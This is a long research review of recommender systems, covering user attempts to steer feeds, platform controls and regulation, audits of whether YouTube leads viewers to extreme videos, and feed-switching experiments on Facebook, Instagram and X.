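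These results depend heavily on the rule for how opinions change. With the paper's numbers, the first item alone moves the person from −1 to 0.1, more than half the length of the scale. Skipping works because of the assumption that people return to their original view when left alone. The third policy also requires people to notice that they have changed, and many of Glickman and Sharot's participants didn't notice an influence on their judgements. Like the penalties on recommenders described earlier, this policy protects the original opinion from good arguments as well as bad ones.

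### The same listener under another algorithm

Cen, Ilyas and Mądry point out in *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* that recommenders commonly rely on the assumption that a person would react to an item the same way whichever algorithm suggested it. This is false if users act strategically, and predictions based on behaviour recorded under one algorithm can then be wrong under another.

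Suppose a music service has been learning mainly from likes, then switches to learning from listening time and tells its listeners. If they respond like the participants in the experiment, the number of likes and dislikes per session will fall by about 45%, from 11.7 to 6.4, even if the songs are the same. An analyst who used likes to judge the new system would conclude that its recommendations were worse. An analyst could also wrongly conclude that recommendations had improved. Cen and colleagues describe a new algorithm that gets more clicks because people dislike its suggestions and press "like" on anything that might change them.

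In Perdomo and colleagues' account of retraining, the data depend on the deployed model. When users try to train their own feeds, the data also depend on what they believe about the model, so a help page or a news story can change the data while the model stays the same. A platform could measure this effect by showing randomly chosen users different explanations of an unchanged ranking, as in the music player experiment.

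The problem is probably worse for some signals than for others. The hints in the experiment had a large effect on likes but no clear effect on average listening time, and platforms such as YouTube and TikTok rely heavily on watch time. Still, the promise of recommendations shortened listening, so watch time can be affected too.

### YouTube's feedback buttons

People who want to steer a feed without changing what they watch can use the controls that platforms provide. The best-known test of these controls is *Does This Button Work?*, which Ricks and McCrosky published for the Mozilla Foundation in 2022. More than 20,000 volunteers installed a browser extension that added a "stop recommending" button to YouTube. When a volunteer pressed it, the extension sent YouTube one of several kinds of feedback, or none for a comparison group. The researchers used a model trained on human judgements to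 check how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the rejected one.

| Feedback sent to YouTube | Unwanted recommendations prevented |
|---|---|
| "Don't recommend channel" | 43% |
| "Remove from watch history" | 29% |
| "Dislike" | 12% |
| "Not interested" | 11% |

YouTube objected that the buttons aren't meant to block whole topics or points of view. That is a fair point about the company's intent, but a person who presses "not interested" on a war video probably hopes to see fewer videos like it.

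Liu, Wu and Resnick (2024) got a very different result in *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*. Their automated accounts each watched many videos on one topic, then tried one method of removing that topic from their recommendations. "Not interested" worked best, removing 88% of the unwanted recommendations from the home page on average. The recommendations beside videos changed little.

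Both results may be right. An automated account has a short history and carries out its strategy consistently, while Mozilla's volunteers had years of viewing history and kept watching whatever they liked. The studies also measured different things, since a video can resemble a rejected one without being on exactly the same topic. The volunteers' experience is the better guide to what an ordinary user can expect, but the automated accounts show that the button can have a strong effect under favourable conditions. Liu and colleagues also surveyed 300 adult YouTube users in the United States and found that 44% did not know the "not interested" button existed.

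### Topic lists and written instructions

Newer controls let people edit the platform's guesses about them. Facebook's Your Algorithm feature lists the interests that the system has inferred from a user's activity and lets the user add or remove topics. In October 2026 Facebook added a chatbot prompt where people can describe what they want in their own words, according to *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026). The prompt covers both the main feed and Reels, Facebook's short videos. Facebook may also ask people who press "interested" or "not interested" what they liked or disliked about the post. This could help with an old weakness of such buttons, which is that a click doesn't show whether someone objects to the post's subject, its creator or how it was made.

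Instagram, which Meta also owns, began testing a similar list for Reels in October 2025. RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users* describes a panel in which people can add or remove interests and view sample videos for each. Social Media Today reported that Meta extended the feature to the Explore page the following April and later to the main feed. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can write a public post that begins "Dear Algo" and asks for more or less of something, and the request lasts three days.

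TikTok has topic settings and keyword filters. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026), who studies news recommenders, notes that TikTok says its topic settings do not eliminate a subject entirely. Trattner sees an advantage in written requests, because "keep my local newspaper, but fewer disaster videos" is easier to write than to set in a menu.

Facebook promises that its recommendations will respond immediately, but the effect may not last. The tests of YouTube's buttons can't show how well the newer tools work, because a written request goes through more steps. A language model has to interpret it, the system has to match it to posts, and the ranking has to give it enough weight. Trattner proposes testing whether an excluded topic returns too early and whether "show less" makes a topic appear less often than a suitable baseline. As with the sleep campaign, a test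 that stopped after a few days could miss the most important part of the result.

### When an instruction conflicts with later behaviour

Meta combines users' written instructions with its existing signals, so the instructions don't override everything else. When someone adds a new interest on Facebook, the system temporarily gives it extra weight, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls*. This makes sense because the system has little behaviour to go on at first. But if the person doesn't watch much of the new material before the extra weight expires, their feed may return to reflecting their older habits. For Threads, Meta has not explained how the system weighs a request against other signals or what happens if two requests conflict, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*.

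Later viewing can offset a user's request to see less of something, even while the system still applies the request. Suppose a system gives disaster videos a score of 0.8 for one user, based on past viewing, and local news a score of 0.5. The user asks for fewer disaster videos, and the system halves their score to 0.4, below local news. After a nearby flood, the user watches two videos about it, and each adds 0.15 to the score before halving. That score rises to 1.1, and half of it is 0.55, so disaster videos outrank local news again.

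It is hard to know what the system should have done, because the user may have changed their mind or may have given in to the impulse they wanted help with. As with the angry TikTok video described earlier, it is impossible to tell which from the viewing record alone. Trattner proposes different rules for different requests. A pause or a removal should last for its stated period unless the user deliberately changes it, and reading one related article shouldn't cancel it. The platform can adjust its response to a softer request to "show less" based on later behaviour, if it makes that clear.

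This seems right for subjects that someone has firmly rejected. The main difficulty is that topics overlap. A system that applied "no disaster videos" literally might hide a flood warning, so Trattner also wants platforms to explain how they interpreted a request and let the user correct it.

Wiping the history does not solve the problem either. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but the system then starts learning from their behaviour again. Someone who reads obsessively about a friend's illness for two weeks, to use Trattner's example, may want to remove only those two weeks. A feed could keep interests from different situations separate. Choi and Lee (2026), in *Tasteply*, built such a feed for the social network Bluesky and tried it with five researchers. One recalled that a niche interest they had briefly indulged while browsing casually on other platforms had kept coming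 back. Another suggested that a click should change only the interests that were active at the time.

### What the law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and how users can influence them. If a platform offers several ways of ordering a feed, it must let users choose and change their preferred one directly. Article 38 requires designated very large platforms and search engines to offer, for each recommender, at least one option that does not rely on profiling, meaning automated use of personal data to assess someone's interests or behaviour. A feed of accounts that the user follows, newest first, is one way to comply, and a list of generally popular posts could be another.

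Neither article gives users a general right to a full reset, as Trattner notes, and neither specifies how much effect a "not interested" button must have. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors do recommend complete and permanent resets, and feedback with "swift, direct and lasting effects". The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when it assesses whether platforms meet their duties to children.

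The digital-rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta in the Netherlands because Facebook and Instagram let people choose a feed without profiling but returned them to the profiled one when they reopened the app or moved to another part of it. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to make the choice persist for Dutch users and easier to find. Meta said it would appeal. The ruling concerned the choice between whole feeds, so it did not decide how long an instruction about a single topic must last.

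Regulators have also begun to object to feeds that are hard to stop watching. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. This is a formal accusation that TikTok can answer before the Commission decides.

California passed a law in 2024 that bars platforms from giving children most kinds of personalised feed without a parent's consent. Its definition of such a feed excludes posts that a user has expressly requested, so the law treats a request differently from an inference about what the child wants. A federal appeals court declined to block most of the law in September 2025. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their platforms, in a case brought by a young woman who said she became addicted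 to them as a child.

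## Testing whether YouTube leads viewers to extreme videos

The best-known claim about feedback loops on YouTube is that recommendations lead viewers down a "rabbit hole", gradually moving them to more extreme videos than they would have chosen for themselves. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a "filter bubble", in which viewers get more of what they already watch but the videos don't become more extreme. Someone who watches gun-rights videos and is recommended ten more of the same kind is in a filter bubble. They are in a rabbit hole if the recommendations gradually lead to videos claiming that school shootings were staged, which they would not have looked for themselves.

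That last condition is the hard one to test, because nobody can observe what the viewer would have watched without the recommendations. Showing that viewers come to believe what they watch, as many people assume, requires separate evidence, since people also watch extreme videos out of curiosity or to laugh at them.

### An engineer's account and a trail of comments

Much of the alarm about YouTube's recommendations began with Guillaume Chaslot, a former Google engineer who had worked on the recommender. In early 2018 he told the *Guardian* that the system put watch time ahead of truth and balance. He had also written a program that picked a video from a search, followed YouTube's recommendations through several layers, and counted which videos came up most. Many of those videos were sensational or conspiratorial. A month later the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the *New York Times*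 that YouTube recommended white supremacist rants after videos of Trump rallies, and videos about ultramarathons after videos about jogging.

Chaslot had worked on YouTube's recommender system, but he had left Google in 2013. His program had no viewing history or preferences, so it showed what YouTube recommended to an unknown viewer who followed every suggestion.

In *Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube*, Ribeiro, Ottoni and colleagues (2019) looked for the same movement among real people. They collected more than 72 million comments from 349 channels and sorted the political channels into three groups. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed controversial subjects such as race and IQ. The "Alt-lite" entertained white supremacist ideas but denied holding them, while the "Alt-right" openly promoted ideas such as a white ethnostate.

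Some commenters moved towards more extreme videos. In 2017, about 1.25 million people commented on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos but not on Alt-right ones. Of those the team could still track in 2018, about 12% commented on an Alt-right video that year, which is more than 60,000 people, or roughly 5% of the original group. The rate was less than half as high among people who had commented only on large media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had earlier commented only on Intellectual Dark Web or Alt-lite videos.

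Comments don't show how people got from one channel to another. Viewers may have followed recommendations, but the hosts also appeared on one another's shows. For example, Joe Rogan interviewed the YouTuber Carl Benjamin, and Benjamin debated the white supremacist Richard Spencer, so a fan could have gone from Rogan to Spencer by following the guests.

Ribeiro and colleagues examined the recommender using over two million recommendations collected between May and July 2019 without any viewing history. A simulated viewer started from an Alt-lite channel and followed YouTube's suggestions of other channels for five steps. About 4% of these walks reached an Alt-right channel. When the viewer followed suggested videos instead, the figure was about 0.05%. Even that figure is probably too high, because the simulation excluded the unrelated channels that made up more than three quarters of the suggestions.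 They warn against bold conclusions, since YouTube might have promoted Alt-right videos more in earlier years and a viewer's history could change the results.

*Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) covers 23 studies of YouTube's recommender and problematic videos. Fourteen implicated the recommender, seven had mixed results and two did not implicate it. The reviewers cautioned that the researchers' models of the recommender might not match how it really worked. Counting studies also doesn't help much if they share a weakness. A study that records only what YouTube offers, or only what people watch, can't show what they would have watched otherwise.

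### What people watched

*Examining the consumption of radical content on YouTube* (2020) uses the browsing records of more than 300,000 Americans from 2016 to 2019, both on and off YouTube. On average, people's viewing did not become more extreme over the months or within a single sitting, as it should have if recommendations were pulling them towards the far right. People who watched far-right videos were a small and stable share of those who watched news on YouTube. They often reached the videos through links on other websites, and they tended to read far-right material elsewhere too.

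These records are especially useful because most come from before YouTube overhauled its recommendations in 2019, so they cover the period that worried Chaslot and Tufekci, which no later experiment can do. But they show what people clicked on, not what YouTube had offered them, and the total could stay stable even if some people started watching extreme videos while others stopped.

For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues surveyed 1,181 Americans from a representative sample in 2020 and logged their browsing, including the recommendations shown to them. A small group did most of the viewing of "alternative" and extremist channels, and its members had already scored high on resentment about race and gender. Many subscribed to the channels or arrived through links from other sites. Non-subscribers rarely saw recommendations for such channels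 and rarely followed the ones they saw.

The same project also found that YouTube still frequently recommended alternative and extremist channels to people who were already watching one, according to a report for the ADL, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism. This is a filter bubble around people with extreme tastes rather than a process that draws in moderates. It could still do harm, perhaps by keeping the attention of someone who would otherwise have lost interest.

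Both studies assume that what people do outside YouTube reflects tastes that YouTube didn't create, which may be partly wrong. Google, which owns YouTube, also tracks people on many other websites, so a visit to a far-right news site might change what YouTube recommends. In that case, the recommender would cause some of the match between people's viewing on and off YouTube. *Auditing the Impact of Cross-Site Web Tracking on YouTube* (2026) describes a way to test whether such visits change recommendations. Automated browsers watch a sports video on YouTube, visit news articles elsewhere from one of six political or misinformation categories, and then return to YouTube's home page.

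### Accounts trained on one kind of politics

Researchers can use automated accounts to record every recommendation, and can make these accounts more realistic than Chaslot's program by giving them a viewing history. Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023) did this in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, using 100,000 simulated viewers, which they divided into five political types from very left to very right. Each simulated viewer watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos that matched its type. It then collected the recommendations on its home page, opened a new video and followed the "up next" suggestion up to 20 times.

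To score a video's politics, the team looked at the people who had shared it on Twitter and counted how many prominent right-wing accounts (R) and left-wing accounts (L) they followed:

slant = (R − L) / (R + L)

If the people who shared a video followed a total of 80 right-wing accounts and 20 left-wing ones, the video would score 0.6, just enough to count as "very right".

The results show a clear filter bubble. The first video on the home page was very right for 65.5% of the very-right viewers and very left for 58% of the very-left ones. There was much weaker evidence of a rabbit hole, in which recommendations become more extreme as the viewer goes on. Over the 20 steps, the average slant of the very-right videos that very-right viewers saw went from 0.77 to 0.79, and the average slant of the very-left videos that very-left viewers saw went from −0.75 to −0.79. Very-right videos became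 more common for the very-right viewers, but their share peaked after one step, at 1.7 times its starting level, and fell to about 1.4 times that starting level by the twentieth.

The slant score is a poor measure of extremity. A dull speech that only Republicans share would score close to 1, while a conspiracy video that both sides share could score 0. Haroon and colleagues therefore also checked the recommendations against existing lists of problematic channels. These channels made up 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth, after which their share declined. About 36% of the simulated viewers came across at least one. But the lists include the Intellectual Dark Web, socialists and religious conservatives as well as QAnon and white-identity channels, so the 36% figure greatly overstates the proportion who reached something dangerous.

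The study also found a bias to the right, with even centrist viewers getting more right-leaning videos than left-leaning or moderate ones. Ibrahim, AlDahoul and colleagues (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States*, ran a similar audit with six political personas and found a bias to the left. The recommender drew viewers away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right. This disagreement between two careful audits suggests that the measured bias depends heavily on how researchers score videos and train the accounts. But neither audit found recommendations growing much more extreme.

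All these accounts behaved unrealistically. Few people watch 100 very-right videos in a row or accept 20 suggestions in a row without looking at them.

### Separating the user from the algorithm

Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) combined real viewing histories with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*. They took sequences of 120 YouTube videos that people had watched from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans between October 2021 and December 2022.

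For each sequence, four logged-in bots watched the first 60 videos, so YouTube had the same information about all four. One bot then carried on copying the person for the remaining 60. The other three stopped copying and followed a rule. One always played the top video in the sidebar, another picked at random from the first 30 videos there, and the third picked at random from the first 15 on the home page. The team scored the politics of every video by its channel and compared the bots' averages over the last 60:

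gap = average score of the copying bot − average score of the rule-following bot

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the person's own choices average 0.20, where higher means further right, and the bot that plays the top suggestion averages 0.12, a gap of 0.08. The two accounts had identical histories up to that point, so the difference must come from who picked the next videos (or from chance, which is why the team ran most of the sequences more than once). Here, the person chose more partisan videos than YouTube would have chosen for them. If YouTube were leading people further right than their own choices, the bot might average 0.25, and the gap would be negative.

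The team did this for 125 sequences, 32 from people who watched almost only centrist channels and 93 from people who watched some or a lot of far-right material. Sequences with far-right material make up only about 1% of all the sequences in the data, so the team included far more of them than a random sample would.

On average, all three rules led to less partisan viewing than the people's own choices. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right material in a person's viewing history. For the bot that played the top suggestion, 20 more far-right videos in the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.06, or three quarters of a standard deviation in the scores. The gap did not change as the bots followed more recommendations. Ribeiro worked on both this study and the earlier one about commenters. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*,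 quotes him as saying that someone who followed the algorithm at random "probably would consume less radical content" than usual.

The result for heavy far-right viewers is less surprising than it sounds, because any system that mixes some popular or unrelated videos into its recommendations will seem moderate compared with a person who watches little except the far right. Centrists are the better test of whether YouTube leads ordinary viewers to extreme videos, and for them the recommender made little difference in either direction.

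The bots also helped explain why, in the earlier browsing records, people who watched several far-right videos close together went on to watch more of them. After such bursts, the rule-following bots watched even fewer far-right videos relative to the people they had been copying. This suggests that the burst reflected a change in what the person wanted, rather than an overreaction by YouTube.

In another experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to copying a moderate viewer. Far-right videos had practically vanished from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, whether the earlier history was 30 videos long or 120. The home page changed more slowly, especially after the longer history, and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 moderate ones. So someone who loses interest in far-right videos can stop getting most of these recommendations fairly quickly, if they watch other things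 and don't keep clicking on what the home page offers.

Hosseinmardi and colleagues call the gap "user preference", which overstates what the experiment shows. If three of the 30 videos in a sidebar are far-right and a person always picks one of those, a bot that picks at random will choose one only 10% of the time, so the gap will be large. But the recommender showed the person all of those far-right videos, which they might never have found otherwise. The experiment shows what happens when people follow recommendations blindly, but not what they would watch without recommendations.

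A bot also doesn't develop new tastes from the videos it watches. A person who sees ten angry videos may begin to look for angrier ones, and the copying bot will reproduce those choices as if YouTube had not influenced them. The same goes for any taste that YouTube helped to form before the records began. The experiment therefore provides strong evidence about exposure after 2019, but little about whether recommendations change what people want.

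The results also depend on some practical compromises, since the records cover only desktop computers and the bots squeezed months of viewing into two or three days.

### Whether slanted recommendations change opinions

To measure opinions, Liu and colleagues recruited people to use a website built to look like YouTube. It contained real videos about gun control or the minimum wage, along with YouTube's own recommendations for them. Participants watched a starting video, chose the next from four suggestions, and continued for up to five videos. The site randomly gave some participants slanted suggestions, three on the same side as the last video and one on the other, and gave the rest two from each side. Liberals and conservatives started with a video from their own side, while moderates started with either. Everyone answered questions about the issue a week before the viewing session and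 immediately after it.

Three experiments followed this plan, with 6,044 people in the final analysis. The slanted suggestions raised the liberal share of the videos people chose by six percentage points among liberals and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives.

Opinions hardly moved on the team's scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The exceptions came from one of the minimum-wage experiments, where the slanted suggestions moved conservatives 0.03 to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 to the right. A shift of 0.05 would result if a fifth of the people moved one step to the right on every five-point question. The experiments were sensitive enough to detect some persuasion, because moderates given slanted suggestions ended up slightly more conservative if they had started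 with a conservative video than if they had started with a liberal one.

A fourth experiment tested the rabbit hole directly by showing 1,032 people a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either became steadily more extreme or stayed at the same level. The increasingly extreme series had no detectable effect on opinions compared with the constant one. The researchers had to assemble the increasingly extreme series themselves because the YouTube recommendations they had collected tended to lead from extreme videos to slightly more moderate ones.

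Participants in the first three experiments spent an average of 23 minutes on the site. That is long for a persuasion experiment. Liu and colleagues reviewed a decade of comparable studies in the same journal and found a median exposure of 101 seconds. It is still very short compared with months of daily viewing. They also cite a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which watching more balanced news had no detectable effect on attitudes. (Experiments on Facebook, Instagram and X have also tracked attitudes for longer.)

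The choice of topics may matter more than the length. Most Americans have heard the arguments about guns and the minimum wage many times. A conspiracy theory or a white nationalist argument may be new to the viewer, and so could have a larger effect. Liu and colleagues avoided such subjects for a good reason, since the experiment might have persuaded participants to adopt extreme views.

### Supply and demand

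If recommendations rarely convert anyone, extreme political channels must have grown so much on YouTube in the 2010s for some other reason. The political scientists Kevin Munger and Joseph Phillips proposed supply and demand. According to *Exploring YouTube’s Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines*, they argued that an audience for radical ideas already existed and YouTube gave it something to watch. Video is cheap to make and YouTube shares its advertising revenue, so people whom no television station would have hired could make a living from a small, loyal audience. Munger and Phillips criticised what they called the "Zombie Bite" model, in which an extreme video infects a moderate viewer.

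This fits the evidence that viewers of extremist channels tend to subscribe to them, arrive from other sites and already hold the relevant attitudes. Munger and Phillips also found that viewing of far-right videos peaked in 2017, about two years before YouTube changed its recommendations to reduce such viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that when the right-wing network Parler shut down, its users found conspiratorial material elsewhere, as one would expect if demand came first.

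Ledwich and Zaitsev went further and argued that YouTube's recommender was a deradicalising influence because it favoured mainstream media over independent channels. They used accounts with no viewing history, so their study could not show what YouTube recommended to someone who already watched extreme channels. The counterfactual bots later provided much better evidence for a version of their conclusion.

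Haroon and colleagues accept that supply and demand both matter, but think the recommender affects how they interact. That seems right, because demand can grow after people discover that something exists, as seems to have happened with the Flat Earth believers described earlier. The recommender also affects supply, because a creator who gets even a modest number of extra views from it has more reason to continue. None of the audits can detect this effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nearly all research on YouTube, including their own, takes the existing stock of videos as given. *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics* (2026) is a recent attempt to study production and consumption together.

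A different objection is that the argument over recommendations understates YouTube's responsibility. In *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow*, Paul quotes a critic who said, in response to Chen and colleagues' findings, that hateful and conspiratorial videos were still too easy to find for anyone who wanted them. Munger and Phillips could agree. If viewers already want these videos, changing the recommendations will do less than removing the videos or refusing to pay for them.

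### Small groups and old versions

The average effect can be near zero even if a few people are strongly affected. If one viewer in 100 were highly susceptible, and slanted recommendations moved that person by 0.5 on Liu and colleagues' scale, half its length, the average would move by only 0.005. Their experiments would almost certainly have missed this, because the smallest effect they could reliably detect was between 0.02 and 0.04. About 247 million Americans use YouTube regularly, according to Paul, and 1% of them is nearly 2.5 million people. There is no evidence that so many are so susceptible, but these experiments can't exclude it. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that even slight amplification could do a lot of harm on a platform of YouTube's size.

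There is also a large gap in the evidence about how the recommender behaved before YouTube changed it in 2019, because nobody outside the company can now run a counterfactual bot on the old version. YouTube said the changes cut the time people spent watching "borderline" videos and harmful misinformation by 50 to 70%. According to Dartmouth's *(Mis)Information Overload*, Chen and colleagues began their study partly because outsiders had not verified YouTube's claims about the changes. If the figures are even roughly right, the old recommender was probably responsible for a good deal of that viewing, and its critics had a better case in 2018 than the later audits suggest.

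As of late 2026, the claim that YouTube routinely turns moderate viewers into extremists looks wrong for the system in place since 2019. There is reasonable support for the weaker claim that YouTube gives people who already watch extreme channels more of the same and occasionally shows such channels to others. Researchers do not yet know how years of such recommendations affect viewers' opinions.

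Most of this evidence is also American, but *From institutional journalism to political extremes* (2026) examines France during the 2022 presidential campaign. Its bots opened the "National News" section of YouTube in a browser without cookies, picked a video at random and let autoplay choose the next four, while recording 20 other recommendations at each step. An audit like this can show what YouTube recommended to a newcomer during an election. But the bots had no history and accepted whatever came next, so the audit, like Chaslot's program, can't show how a viewer's history and choices affect the recommendations.

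## Switching ranked feeds on and off at Facebook, Instagram and X

The experiments on YouTube used bots or an imitation of the site. On Facebook, Instagram and X, researchers have changed the real feeds of thousands of people for weeks or months and then asked them about politics. Most questions were about opinions, such as whether the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were acceptable, or feelings, such as warmth towards the other party. Researchers seldom asked what people wanted to see in a feed, so these experiments are better evidence about political persuasion than about preferences.

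### Three months of chronological feeds

A team led by Andrew Guess, a political scientist at Princeton, ran the best-known experiment with Meta during the 2020 US presidential election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (2023). From 24 September to 23 December 2020, a randomly chosen group got a chronological feed and the rest kept the ranked one.

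*A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) describes large effects of the change on what people saw and did. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms and liked, commented and reshared less. They spent 36% more time on TikTok and 20% more on YouTube. On Facebook, the share of content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two thirds, while exposure to uncivil content fell by almost half. Content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of the feed to 48.1%, but content from the other side also fell, from 20.7% to 18.7%.

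Guess's team had expected the chronological feed to reduce both affective polarisation, which is hostility towards the other party, and issue polarisation, which is disagreement between the parties' supporters over policy. After three months, neither was significantly lower in the chronological group. The groups also did not differ significantly in what they knew about the election or in whether they voted.

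Axios' *New research suggests Facebook algorithm doesn't drive polarization* (2023) draws a stronger conclusion from this than the experiment can support. The participants already used Facebook or Instagram, and the experiment tested whether three months without ranking would change them, not how ranking had affected them before.

A chronological feed is also an odd baseline for judging a ranked feed. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* points out that a chronological feed doesn't penalize people who post constantly to get attention. Switching to it removed some uncivil posts and added some untrustworthy ones, and the effects of those changes on attitudes could have partly cancelled each other out.

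Other experiments from the same partnership changed one feature at a time. Removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds cut the political news they saw but had no significant effect on polarisation. Reducing posts from like-minded sources by about a third had no measurable effect on eight political attitudes. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports that removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on polarisation, knowledge or turnout.

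Michael Wagner, the academic the partnership appointed as its observer, called the studies rigorous but said that Meta had "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence. A later dispute over the feed experiment showed why their independence mattered.

### Meta's emergency measures

During the experiment, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking, many meant to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess's team did not report these changes. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (*Science*, 2024) that the changes had altered the control group's feed. They used a separate Meta dataset to track views of more than a thousand news outlets, and found that untrustworthy outlets' share of views fell by about 24% after the election.

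The size of this drop matters because Guess's team had found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. With the chronological feed's share set at 100, the ranked feed's was 59.1. If the emergency changes cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the study, it would have been 59.1/0.76, or about 78, without them. The ranked feed would then have had only 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological one.

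That correction is rough. The drop began on election day and covered only the last 51 of the study's 91 days, so 22% is too low an estimate. However, a surge in false claims after the election may have hidden part of the effect of the changes. The two teams also defined untrustworthy sources differently. Facebook's ordinary ranking probably showed less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed, but by a smaller margin than the published figure.

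The control feed seems to have changed more than once. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. The memo describes 12 of the 63 changes. On 30 November, Facebook stopped demoting posts with keywords for voter-fraud claims. In early December, it stopped demoting posts that its software rated as likely hate speech or incitement. The timing of most of the other changes is still not public.

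According to Jackson, Guess's team stood by its methods and results and said it had warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. The original paper acknowledged that a different ranking system might have given different results. That is a fair defence of the experiment as a test of the feed Facebook ran that autumn, but readers could not have known how unusual that feed was.

Bagchi and colleagues give a reason not to generalise from the null results on polarisation. If the emergency measures made the ranked feed calmer than usual, replacing it with a chronological one would have had less effect than at another time. The researchers have no data on attitudes, so they can't show that the null results were wrong.

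### Turning the ranked feed on at X

Guess's team could only switch the ranked feed off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested switching it both on and off. They could do this because X lets users choose between a ranked "For you" feed and a chronological "Following" feed. They ran the experiment in the summer of 2023 without X's help.

They recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks and paid them to stay on it. About half the users of each feed therefore switched to the other. In the final survey, 85% of the 4,965 respondents said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

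| At the end of the study | Chronological throughout | Switched to ranked | Ranked throughout | Switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for sharing Republican policy priorities (0 to 100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Considered the Trump investigations unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed conservative accounts | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
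| Used X no less than before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |

Turning the ranked feed on moved several opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched scored 4.7 points higher on Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were 5.5 points more likely to call the Trump investigations unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. They were also less likely to have reduced their use of X.

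Turning the ranked feed off had no significant effect on any outcome in the table. A shortage of participants doesn't explain this, since about 3,760 people started on the ranked feed, compared with about 1,200 on the chronological one. On an index combining all the questions about policy and current events, turning the feed on moved people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, enough to take someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. If turning it off had reversed this, the index would have fallen by 0.12. Instead, it rose by an estimated 0.02, and the margin of error makes a fall of more than about 0.03 unlikely.

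Feelings towards the parties did not change in either direction, nor did party identification, but seven weeks of the ranked feed apparently could change what some people thought of a news story. Most of this change came from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to compare groups reliably.

Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the ranked one, while the share of liberal posts rose only from 32% to 33%. (Liberal posts outnumbered conservative ones in both feeds, and the sample had more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.) The share of posts from news organisations changed much more, falling from 26.7% to 11.3%, and the share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%. The experiment can't show whether people's opinions moved because they saw more conservative posts, more posts from activists or less news.

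### Followed accounts that stay in the feed

Gauthier and colleagues think turning the ranked feed on and turning it off have different effects because the ranked feed changes which accounts people follow. It shows users posts from conservative activists they have never followed, and some users like the posts and follow the activists. If these users later switch to the chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts they follow, they still see the activists' posts, so the ranked feed continues to affect what they read.

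Good evidence supports the first part of this loop. Among the 2,387 participants who shared their account names, people who switched to the ranked feed followed a larger number of conservative activists than those who stayed on the chronological one. They did not follow a larger number of liberal accounts or news outlets. People who switched the ranked feed off kept following much the same kinds of accounts as before.

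The researchers also recorded what some participants would have seen in their chronological feeds at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts was nine percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks on the ranked feed than in those of people who had never switched. The two groups did not differ in this way before the experiment. The sample was small, but this is direct evidence that using a ranked feed for a time can change what a person later sees in a chronological one.

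New follows probably can't explain the whole shift in opinion, however. The share of people who followed conservative accounts rose by 3.7 points, while anti-Zelensky sentiment rose by 7.4. Even if every additional follower had turned against Zelensky, that would account for only half the rise. This comparison is rough, because both estimates are imprecise and people who already followed such accounts may have added more of them. Participants also saw posts from accounts they didn't follow, which could have persuaded them directly.

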